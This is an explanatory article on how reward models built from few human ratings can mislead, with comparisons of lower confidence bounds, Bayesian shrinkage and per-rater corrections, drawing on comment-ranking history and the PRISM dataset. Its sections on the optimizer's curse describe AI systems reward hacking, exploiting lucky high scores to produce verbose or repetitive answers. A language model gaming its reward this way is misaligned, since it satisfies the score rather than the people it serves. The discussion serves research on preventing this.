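# Pessimism, shrinkage and uncertainty in reward models trained on few human ratings

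## Why a reward built on few ratings misleads

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's response by predicting how much people would like it. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to give responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a tactful reply or an engaging story, but most people can say which of two they prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat such checks as a complement to human ratings because the checks measure correctness but not helpfulness, safety or tone.

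Ratings cost money, so most responses get one or none. A score based on a single rating may be high by chance, and a procedure that searches for high scores will tend to find such scores.

### From ratings to a score

The usual rating is a comparison: a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn these picks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

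$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood. That is, they look for the reward function under which the choices that raters actually made are most probable. With $n$ comparisons, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, they maximize

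$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

In practice $r$ is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.

A reward model is commonly used in two ways. In training, an algorithm adjusts the language model in small steps to raise its average score minus a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model (typically the version from before this stage). In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses from the language model and returns the one with the highest score, without any retraining.

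A reward model's score is used as a plain number, with no indication of whether it is well supported or a guess. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, points out that the standard procedure neglects epistemic uncertainty, the part that more ratings would reduce.

### Where the ratings run thin

The Bradley-Terry model suits leagues in which teams meet often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a public chatbot arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modeling, the items compared are single responses, and each is typically compared only once. N responses therefore yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons.

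The formula fails on such data if every response has its own free score. After a single match, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores widens, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. A reward model avoids this by computing each score from features of the text, so a rating of one response also affects the scores of responses with similar features. The score of a new response is therefore about as reliable as the ratings of similar responses.

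Real datasets differ in how many ratings they hold. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared their own dataset, Community Alignment, with two older ones: HH, an early collection of judgments on helpful and harmless dialogue, and PRISM, which recruited 1,500 people to study how preferences vary. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found few datasets that keep several raters' labels on the same item; the main one was MultiPref. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA paid several specialist raters per comparison. The densest of these collections comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike the outputs of language models are.

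| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 (two crowd workers, two experts) | Jha |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3 to 5, of which 3 count | Wang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | Zhang and colleagues |
| Artificial Hivemind | 500 | 25 | *Artificial Hivemind* |

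Collecting more ratings per pair means covering fewer prompts, and the last row, with 25 ratings per pair, covers only 50. One rating per pair is still the norm. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strong a preference is, discarded three of every four MultiPref ratings before training "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

Some kinds of response can also go unrated because raters never see them. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday prompts and examined the answers in sets of four, about the most a rater usually chooses from. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned toward traditional values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised those shares to 60% and 53%. The models could therefore give such answers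 when asked, and the gap came from how developers draw the candidates. As a language model is trained to raise its score, its outputs also drift toward responses unlike any in the rated data, and Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy on the old comparisons does not guarantee accuracy on these new responses. Researchers describe both as problems of coverage, meaning how well the rated data represent the responses that a good system would give.

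Data on individual raters is also limited. The median rater made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, which is little data for learning what one person values across all the subjects people raise with a chatbot. HH drew on only 115 raters, so each must have made many comparisons, but the published data do not record which rater made each choice.

### The highest score is often the luckiest

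Suppose 100 responses are all equally good, with a true value of 0, and each rating equals the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ten responses have one rating each. The other 90 have ten ratings each, and their score is the average, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The highest score among the ten will be about 1.5 on average. Among the 90 it will be about 0.8, even though that group is nine times larger. Someone who picks the response with the highest score will pick one with a single rating about 90% of the time, and will expect it to be much better than the others even though it is only as good as they are.

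James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on business decisions. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for options of equal true value. On average, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The effect does not require biased estimates. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its estimate overshoots by at least as much. If the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's overshoot averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

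The overshoot is largest when the options are equally good. When they differ, the best one wins more often and the overshoot shrinks, though less quickly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) identifies an error in that paper's simulation. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the winner's overshoot is 0.54, not 0.22. Shared errors also weaken the optimizer's curse. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

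In the example with 100 responses, the mistaken pick does no harm because every response is worth the same. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a case where it does harm. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are very noisy, and the highest is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

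Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Their test items have correct answers, so the findings apply to human ratings only by analogy, but Hu and Tang themselves identify overoptimization of reward models as the corresponding phenomenon. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including one that discounts gains based on earlier pilot runs, did not beat the simple rule over whole runs, so correcting an inflated score can fail to improve the choice of rewrite.

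The overshoot grows with more search, though slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-N sampling, gives the standard result that the expected maximum of N normal draws grows like √(2 log N), which increases without limit.

This is one route to reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the reward model without being better by the standard that the score stands for. Liu and colleagues attribute the danger to the gap between a reward model's average error and its error on the response that optimization selects. A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still badly misjudge that response. Typical symptoms are repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated answers. Best-of-N sampling only selects from responses the language model already produces, so, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, its chance of finding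 a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of draws, whereas training can make a rare exploit common.

Some reward hacking has causes other than chance errors in the ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, among the usual errors in preference data, the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful. If most raters share this bias, collecting ten times as many ratings will only make the reward model learn it more reliably, and corrections for having few ratings won't remove it.

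### What a spread of ratings can mean

Scattered ratings are a natural reason to trust a score less, but how to treat them depends on why they are scattered. If there are too few ratings, collecting more will help. More ratings will also help if raters are careless or inconsistent, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. But if people want different things, no number of ratings will make them agree.

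Raters can be quite inconsistent, even when they judge answers to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time, and 59% of the time when they had first called the difference slight. The group was small, and a changed answer may reflect near-indifference more than inattention.

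The spread between raters is wider. Jha found that the two experts on a MultiPref item gave different labels 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 items where both experts agreed with each other and both crowd workers did too, the two pairs still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that rating errors alone could produce this many reversals. Suppose that all raters hold the same view and each records the wrong side one time in five. A rater would then match their own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), as in the repeat test, and two unanimous pairs would contradict each other on about 11% of items. Reversals at this rate therefore don't prove that experts and crowd workers hold different views, though the calculation is too rough to prove that they agree, because it ignores ties and applies an error rate from one task to another.

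Following the same people over many choices gives better evidence of lasting differences between them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and averaged each person's choices over a series of prompts, so that mistakes could partly cancel out. In every country, a substantial share of people still clearly favored each combination of the values on offer.

Current practice often blurs these causes. Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings of a comparison that agree most, and drop the comparison if even those differ by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something. This filter removes careless ratings, but also those of careful raters who saw the matter differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) at least separates epistemic uncertainty, represented by the spread among several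 models of the same task, from rater disagreement, represented by the spread among several raters of the same item. But the rater spread still includes carelessness, and measuring that spread requires several ratings per item, which most datasets lack.

When ratings are plentiful, a reward model trained on pooled labels can distinguish a unanimous verdict from an even split, because unanimity widens the reward gap and an even split pulls it toward zero. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) overstates the problem in this case when it argues that such a model cannot make the distinction. But a gap of zero doesn't show whether raters disagree strongly or have no preference, and with one rating per pair there is no split to observe.

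### Three ways to discount a thin score

Ranking by a lower confidence bound (LCB) scores each option by its estimated value minus a margin that is larger when there is less data. Shrinkage moves each estimate toward an average, and moves it further when it rests on less data. This is essentially the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse. In the theory of offline bandits, which studies how to choose well from a fixed record of past choices and their results, pessimism means picking the option whose worst plausible value, given the data, is highest.

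Methods based on pessimism, shrinkage or uncertainty all lower a high score that rests on few ratings, and their merit depends on how they affect reward hacking, exploration and the views of minority raters. They are meant to reduce reward hacking, but they may also reduce exploration, because a response ranked low for lack of ratings may never reach the raters who could show that it is good. Minority views may lose influence too, because a group that supplies few ratings provides little evidence for its preferences, even when its members agree completely.

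## Ranking comments by votes with a lower bound or a Bayesian average

Web programmers had to deal with scores based on few votes before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings. Readers vote comments, products or jokes up or down, and the site has to put the best first. This is the simplest case, because each item's score depends only on its own votes. An unknown share $p$ of readers would vote an item up, and $k$ of the $n$ voters so far have done so. The site has to rank items by $p$ knowing only $k$ and $n$.

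### The Wilson lower bound

Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, describes two scores that rank items badly. Subtracting down votes from up votes puts an item with 5,500 up and 4,500 down ahead of one with 600 up and 400 down, even though the second has a larger share of up votes. Ranking by that share puts an item with 2 up votes out of 2 ahead of one with 100 out of 101. Miller instead recommends ranking by a lower confidence bound on the share, using a formula Edwin B. Wilson worked out in 1927.

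Wilson's method looks for all the true shares that are compatible with the votes. A share $p$ is compatible if the observed share $\hat p = k/n$ lies within $z$ standard errors of it:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The number $z$ sets the degree of caution, and 1.96 gives a 95% interval. The smallest compatible share is the item's score:

$$W = \frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

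The standard error here depends on the candidate share $p$, which matters when votes are few. After 5 up votes out of 5, a standard error based on the observed share would be zero, and so would the margin. Wilson's bound for a unanimous item is $n/(n+z^2)$, so 5 of 5 scores 5/8.84, or 0.57. The bound also ranks the items in both of Miller's examples correctly. The item with 600 of 1,000 scores 0.57, against 0.54 for the item with more votes, and 2 of 2 scores 0.34, against 0.95 for 100 of 101.

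### The Bayesian average and the cost of ranking too high

A post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, objected to this solution. *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* starts from a prior, meaning a distribution of true shares that the site assumes before it sees an item's votes. The post uses a beta distribution, whose two parameters $a$ and $b$ act like up votes and down votes that every item receives in advance. After $k$ up votes out of $n$, the distribution for that item becomes Beta$(a+k,\ b+n-k)$, and its mean is

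$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n} = \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n} + \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the item's own share of up votes and the prior average, so the method is a form of shrinkage. The item's own share gains weight as votes come in. The post proposes setting $a/(a+b)$ to the share of up votes across the whole site and estimating $a+b$ from the full voting record, which makes the method a form of empirical Bayes. A large $a+b$ means items differ little in quality, so scores shrink strongly toward the average.

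Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, also moved to a beta distribution, and called the earlier lower bound a "hack". The new method keeps the pessimism but gets it from a loss function, a rule for how much each kind of mistake costs. Ranking an item too high costs $L$ times as much as ranking it too low by the same distance. Raising the score $X$ by a small step then adds $L$ steps of loss if the true share is below $X$, and saves one step if it is above. The two balance when $L \cdot P(p<X) = P(p>X)$, which gives

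$$P(p < X) = \frac{1}{1+L}$$

Miller suggests $L = 5$, which sets the score so that the true share has a one-in-six chance of being below it. With $L = 1$ the score is the median, which is not pessimistic. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% below its lower end, which corresponds to $L = 39$. Few people who choose 95% out of habit would say that ranking a comment too high is 39 times worse than ranking it too low.

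The source of the pessimism affects how a method scores unrated items. Wilson's bound is 0 for an item that a hundred voters have all voted down, and Miller's 2009 code also returns 0 for an item with no votes. Under the 2012 method with $L = 5$ and a flat prior, an unrated item scores 0.17 and one with five down votes scores 0.03, so the unrated item still ranks low, but above the one that everybody disliked.

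### Two comments in seven rankings

Suppose one comment has 5 up votes out of 5 and another has 40 out of 50.

| Score | 5 of 5 | 40 of 50 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of up votes | 1.00 | 0.80 | 5 of 5 |
| Wilson lower bound, $z$ = 1.96 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 40 of 50 |
| Wilson lower bound, $z$ = 1.28 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Posterior mean, Beta(1,1) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 5 of 5 |
| Posterior mean, Beta(10,10) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 40 of 50 |
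| Miller's 2012 score, $L$ = 5 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 5 of 5 |
| Wilson upper bound, $z$ = 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 5 of 5 |

The Wilson interval already includes some shrinkage. Its midpoint is $(k+z^2/2)/(n+z^2)$, the share of up votes after adding about two up votes and two down votes. The midpoints are almost equal, at 0.783 for the comment with five votes and 0.779 for the one with fifty. The lower bound subtracts a margin of 0.22 from the first and 0.11 from the second, so the comment with fifty votes ranks higher. A smaller $z$ shrinks the margins, and below about 1.4 the comment with five votes ranks higher.

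The two posterior means differ only in the prior. Both priors average 0.5, but under Beta(1,1) every true share of up votes is equally common, so five up votes out of five are good evidence of an excellent comment. Under Beta(10,10), 95% of comments have a true share between 0.29 and 0.71. A comment with 5 of 5 is then probably an ordinary one whose first votes happened to be positive, and its votes get only 20% of the weight in the posterior mean. The fifty votes on the other comment get 71%, which is enough to show that it is unusually good.

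Miller's 2012 score is nearly the same for both comments, so a slightly larger $L$ would reverse their order. The upper bound is higher for the comment with five votes because its true share could still be close to 1. Ranking by the upper bound is useful for finding out which new items are good.

### Guilty until proven innocent

The LessWrong post mainly criticizes Miller's 2009 formula for having no parameters for the site, so the same votes get the same score everywhere. On a site where most items get only up votes, an item with 40 up votes out of 50 has a poor record, and one with 5 out of 5 is probably typical. If most items get voted down, 40 out of 50 shows rare quality, while 5 out of 5 may be luck. In the discussion, the post's author added that a lower bound makes every item "guilty until proven innocent", whereas the posterior mean starts each item at the site's average, but conceded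 that which is better is debatable.

Several commenters doubted that the difference matters. One pointed out that Wilson's bound is usually close to a Bayesian lower bound based on Beta(½,½), and another, who had ranked vendors with both, remembered no gap above about 10%. But this shows only that two lower bounds agree. A posterior mean with a different prior can reverse the order, as the table shows. The post's author thought the differences could be large but couldn't say whether they were large on typical data. A commenter then raised the better objection that badly chosen values of $a$ and $b$ could make the Bayesian average much worse, so its advocate should test it on a few toy datasets before recommending it to everyone.

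Miller's loss function clarifies what they disagreed about. If the site knows the prior and readers gain in proportion to an item's quality, the posterior mean is the best score to rank by, and subtracting a further margin only makes the ranking worse. A margin needs a separate reason, such as when a bad item at the top does more harm than a missed good one, which is plausible for medical advice but less so for jokes. A lower bound can also serve as a crude substitute for a trustworthy prior, and the LessWrong author suggests that this is why Miller's method needs a lower bound.

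### When the Bayesian average removes the optimizer's curse

Ranking by posterior mean removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right, and the proof is short. Let $D$ be all the votes, $m_i = E[p_i \mid D]$ the posterior mean for item $i$, and $i^*$ the item with the highest posterior mean. Given the votes, there is nothing random about which item that is, so

$$E[p_{i^*} \mid D] = m_{i^*}$$

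On average, the chosen item is exactly as good as its estimate. This is not true of the raw share. The raw share is unbiased for an item of given quality, but the choice depends on the votes, so the relevant average is over items with the same votes. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning", as quoted by a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Suppose that the true upvote shares of comments on a site follow Beta(10,10). Comments that start with 5 upvotes out of 5 then have an average true share of 0.60. The raw share of 1.00 is 0.40 too high. Assuming a Beta(1,1) prior gives an estimate of 0.86, which is still 0.26 too high and wrongly ranks such a comment above one with 40 of 50. A prior flatter than the true distribution therefore corrects only part of the overestimate. Wilson's lower bound of 0.57 happens to be close here, but it would be 0.29 too low on a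 site where true shares follow Beta(1,1).

Correcting the estimate doesn't always change the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic, but the decision may still be sound. If all items have the same number of votes and share a prior, shrinkage lowers the high scores but keeps the items in the same order. Datasets with one rating per response are close to this case, so pulling every score toward a single average would do little to change which response ranks first.

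*Meta-analysis with a single study* measured the correction in simulated trials. Among trials with statistically significant results, the raw estimates overstated the size of the effect by 0.21 on average, while the Bayesian estimates understated it by 0.01. Across all trials, the raw estimates were 0.10 too large on average and the Bayesian estimates were 0.06 too small. The Bayesian estimates also had a smaller typical error in both cases.

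These results depend on a good prior, and Ben-Haim asks where one is supposed to come from. *False discovery rates*, a statistics paper on empirical Bayes, also cautions that posterior estimates stay valid for items the analyst picks after seeing the data only if the analyst can reliably estimate the distribution of true effects, which is notoriously difficult.

One vote per item isn't enough to estimate $a+b$, the strength of the prior. The chance of an up vote is $a/(a+b)$, which can be the same for any value of $a+b$, so a site full of middling items produces the same mix of votes as one where readers love half the items and hate the rest. Two votes per item are enough to distinguish these cases, because the votes agree 67% of the time under Beta(1,1) and 52% of the time under Beta(10,10). Most preference datasets have only one rating per pair, so we can't tell from the ratings how strongly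 to shrink each pair's score. We have to assume the strength or estimate it from similar responses.

Systematic errors are a harder problem than a prior with the wrong spread. Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the Bayesian solution assumes at least one of the hypotheses considered is true. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it.) When every hypothesis leaves out the same source of error, more data may not correct it. The vote model, for example, assumes that voters act independently, but in the LessWrong discussion a user admitted to considering an item's current total when voting. Suppose early up votes attract others, so that a comment with a true share of 0.60 gets 400 up votes out of 500. Its posterior mean under Beta(10,10) is 0.79 and its Wilson lower bound is 0.76. Both are far too high, and more such votes would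 only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Demski sees more promise in calibration, which means checking past estimates against what happened and correcting for consistent overestimation. This works for common scores but can't do much for extreme scores that have hardly ever occurred, which are the ones a strong optimizer looks for. *AISC team report* (2023) adds that the best-looking options usually lie far from the well-studied ones, so their estimates depend mostly on the prior. A commenter on Demski's essay replied that a large enough set of hypotheses will contain the right one, but the discussion didn't settle whether that solves the problem or only eases it.

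### What a small group loses

Suppose three people with an uncommon taste find an item that suits it, and all three vote it up. With $z$ = 1.96, its lower bound is 0.44, so it ranks below an item that 30 of 50 voters like, which scores 0.46. The first item ranks lower only because it has so few votes. A fourth up vote would raise its lower bound to 0.51, but an item near the bottom of a page may never get that vote.

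Neither the lower bound nor the Bayesian average is consistently more favorable to small groups, because the ranking depends on how cautious each method is. The lower bound puts the small group's favorite first when $z$ is below about 1.84. Strong shrinkage can lower the favorite's rank just as a large $z$ does. Under Beta(1,1) the favorite leads by 0.80 to 0.60, but under Beta(10,10) it falls just behind, at 0.565 against 0.571.

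The score estimates the share of all voters who like an item, so more votes don't always raise it. Cao (2018), in *Improved Online Wilson Score Interval Method for Community Answer Quality Ranking*, observes that Wilson's bound ranks controversial answers, those with nearly equal up and down votes, lower even when they are enlightening, and may lead people to write blander answers. Cao therefore averages the bound with a measure of attention, the item's votes as a fraction of those on the most-voted answer. This helps answers that many people argue about but hurts those that few have seen. If the two parts count equally and 50 votes is the maximum, the item with 3 of 3 drops to 0.25 and the one with 30 of 50 rises to 0.73.

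With star ratings, disagreement also widens the margin between the average and its lower bound. Miller (2014), in *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, ranks items by the lower end of a Bayesian interval for their average rating, and calculates that an item with only one-star and five-star ratings needs about twice as many ratings as one with evenly spread ratings to reach the same precision. With 50 ratings each and the same 3-star average, the evenly spread item scores 2.69 and the polarized one 2.57. The larger deduction is statistically correct because the average of polarized ratings is less certain, but it lowers the score of an item that divides people even if every rater is sure of their opinion.

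The people who vote may also not be representative of the people who read. Miller notes that many people who find something mediocre don't bother to rate it, and suggests ranking by upvotes per view. That would guard against ranking an item highly only because indifferent readers didn't vote. But it would also lower the score of a comment that a minority likes each time someone outside that group viewed it without upvoting it.

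### What websites did with it

Reddit's use of the method is the best documented. According to Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), Mike Schiraldi of Reddit wrote to the question-and-answer site about the method in February 2009, and Reddit introduced it after about six months of testing. The cartoonist Randall Munroe explained on Reddit's blog that a comment with 10 up votes and 1 down vote may rank above one with 40 up votes and 20 down votes. If that ranking is wrong, new votes will soon correct it because the comment is near the top. The correction doesn't work for a good comment near the bottom, which gets few new votes. It also requires a continuing supply of votes, whereas a reward model often learns from a fixed set of ratings.

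Reddit seems to have used a smaller margin than Miller's. In *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (2016), the programmer amix reproduces the formula with $z$ = 1.28. At that setting, 5 of 5 ranks above 40 of 50, and the small group's favorite scores 0.65 against 0.51. An earlier copy by amix (2013) has $z$ = 1.0 and takes the square root of the whole numerator, so it doesn't compute Wilson's bound. The error may have been in Reddit's code or introduced in copying.

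Other sites later adopted the method, including Yelp and Digg, according to Miller, and the Chinese site Zhihu, according to Cao. mitodl's *Sorting* documents the method as the "Best" option on an MIT forum, and Blender's *Change default comments sorting* records a switch to it on the graphics project's own platform. *New “Best” comment sorting system* announced that LessWrong had made it the default for new users. One user there asked whether it was a bug that comments with a score of −5 sometimes ranked above comments near zero. This follows from the formula, because a comment with 10 up votes and 15 down votes has a lower bound of 0.23, while a comment with one of each has a lower bound of 0.09.

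Stack Overflow doubted that such orderings would suit its own site, partly because readers would find them confusing. It also had fewer votes than Reddit and took reputation points from users who voted down, so down votes were probably rarer. On such a site, a high share of up votes may reflect the penalty for voting down as much as it reflects quality.

Evidence on how well the method works is thin and mostly unfavorable. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that the earliest comments still stay on top, the problem the method was meant to solve. Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, rejects the Wilson sort in its documentation because the sort ignores time and leaves newer comments unseen at the bottom. *Comment ranking algorithms* (2020) simulated visitors who read and vote, and counted upvotes per visitor. Reddit's formula got 0.836,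 simple subtraction 0.848 and the Bayesian average 0.878, against 0.607 for a random order. This was a single simulation, and its author doubts how far the results generalize. Still, the results suggest that caution about new comments can do more harm than good when the ranking also determines which comments get votes.

### From separate items to shared features

A reward model scores features of the text, so it has no separate vote count for each response. Miller describes how a site that ranks items by votes can also use features. If items with a photo tend to do better, the site can start them with three up votes, and it can rank an unrated item by a well-known author above one by a stranger. The prior then depends on features, and votes on old items affect the scores of new ones. A reward model's score for a new response is entirely a prediction from features.

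Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, apply shrinkage to comparisons. On their website, people choose between two ideas at a time and can add their own. In a survey for the New York City Mayor's Office, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses, about 22 each, and submitted 464 ideas. The statistical model assumes that people's values for an idea follow a normal distribution around that idea's average appeal, and that these averages have their own prior. It can therefore estimate how much a person would like an idea they never saw from other people's answers. An idea's final score is its estimated chance of beating another random idea when a random respondent compares the two.

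If raters have judged many similar responses, a margin based only on a response's own count of ratings is too wide. But when scores depend on shared features, a lucky rating for one response also raises the scores of others. If raters happened to like the few verse answers they saw, every answer in verse gets a higher score, and a search for the highest score will keep finding verse. Shrinking each response's score separately can't correct this shared error. The correction has to apply to the estimated value of verse itself, and the margin has to be wider when the ratings give less information about a response's combination of features.

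Someone also has to choose which average the scores shrink toward. Shrinking a Welsh-language answer's score toward the average for all answers imposes the majority's standard on it. The average for other Welsh answers fits better, but it may be based on only a few ratings.

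## Shrinkage for 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset

Shrinkage can correct for differences between raters as well as between items. One person's 70 out of 100 may mean the same as another's 50, and six ratings are too few to tell how generous a rater is. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, estimates how each rater uses the scale and pulls that estimate toward the average for all raters.

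The method needs data that record who gave each rating, and its main test uses PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, about 46 per person.

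Unlike a simple choice between two answers, a slider records how much better one is than the other. But Kirk and colleagues warn that slider scores are harder to compare between people. Participants also chose their own topics, so two people seldom rated the same answer. Someone with a low average may be strict, or may have asked about subjects the models handled badly.

### A slope and an offset for each rater

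Raj handles this by using a reward model as a common yardstick. One reward model, built on the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learns from everybody's preferences together. It then gives each answer $x$ a score $\hat r(x)$, and a straight line converts that score to rater $j$'s own scale:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\,\hat r(x_{ji}) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

Here $s_{ji}$ is the rating that person $j$ gave to answer $i$. The offset $\beta_j$ is high for generous raters, the slope $\alpha_j$ is large for people who spread their ratings widely, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is noise.

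Raj first fits a separate line to each person's ratings, then moves its slope toward the population mean:

$$\hat\alpha_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

$V_j$ is the variance in one person's fitted slope due to chance, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes across people. The fitted slopes vary more than the true ones because they include noise, so Raj estimates $\tau^2$ as the variance of the fitted slopes minus the average $V_j$. If the result is negative, the method sets $\tau^2$ to zero and everyone gets the population slope. The offset is shrunk in the same way, using its own variances.

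On PRISM, Raj estimates $\tau^2$ at 26.2 for slopes and 115.7 for offsets, and the standard deviation of the noise at 23.5 points. With $n$ ratings, the chance variance of an offset is about $23.5^2/n$. The slope has the same chance variance if the reward model's scores for that person's answers have a variance of 1, which is plausible given the noise levels Raj reports. These values give the following weights on a person's own fit.

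| Ratings | $V$ | Weight for the offset | Weight for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 27.6 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Suppose a rater's own line lies 20 points above the average rater's. The method treats this rater as 11 points more generous than average after six ratings, and 19 points more generous after 100.

### What the correction gained

Raj tested the method on the 1,394 people with at least six usable ratings, fitting the lines on four fifths of each person's ratings and predicting the rest. The root mean square error was 25.52 points with one global line, 23.73 with a separate line for each person and 23.33 with shrinkage. Shrinkage therefore supplied less than a fifth of the 8.58% improvement, and the rest came from giving people their own lines.

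Shrinkage matters more when ratings are few. In a test that limited the number of ratings per person, the shrunken lines beat the global line from five ratings onward, while separate lines needed 20 to match it. At about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the global line. With the correct variances, the formula would do at least as well as the global line on average, so this result suggests that the estimated variances were wrong. Fitting a line to three points leaves little information for estimating noise. Raj recommends using the global line until a person has given five ratings.

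The method mainly learns how generously each person rates. Shrinking the offsets alone improved results by 7.46%, and it helps even when the reward model's scores are shuffled so that they carry no information. Only the small remaining improvement, which comes from the slopes, depends on the reward model.

The random split also inflates the improvement somewhat, because ratings from the same conversation can appear in both the training and test sets. When Raj held out whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.88%. P-GenRM, a rival method that assigns users to learned types, reached 8.13% on that test but needs extra computation each time it runs.

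In the closest replication, which used harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), the error fell by 9.66%. That dataset has 150 ratings from each of 100 people, so the result confirms that people use a scale differently but hardly tests shrinkage on sparse feedback. The raters were all based in the United States, and they rated how harmful prompts were, not how good a model's responses were.

Raj also tested the correction on HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores answers on five qualities, including coherence and verbosity, without identifying the raters. The test treats the five qualities as five raters. In reward models trained to predict coherence, the correction cut the coherence error by 42% for Phi-3-medium-14B but raised it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. When Raj trained the same models on verbosity instead, the coherence error fell by 42 to 43% on all of them, and the verbosity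 error rose. When the correction fails, it therefore seems to fail on the quality that the model was trained to predict. A smaller Llama model also showed gains on both PRISM and *PluriHarms*.

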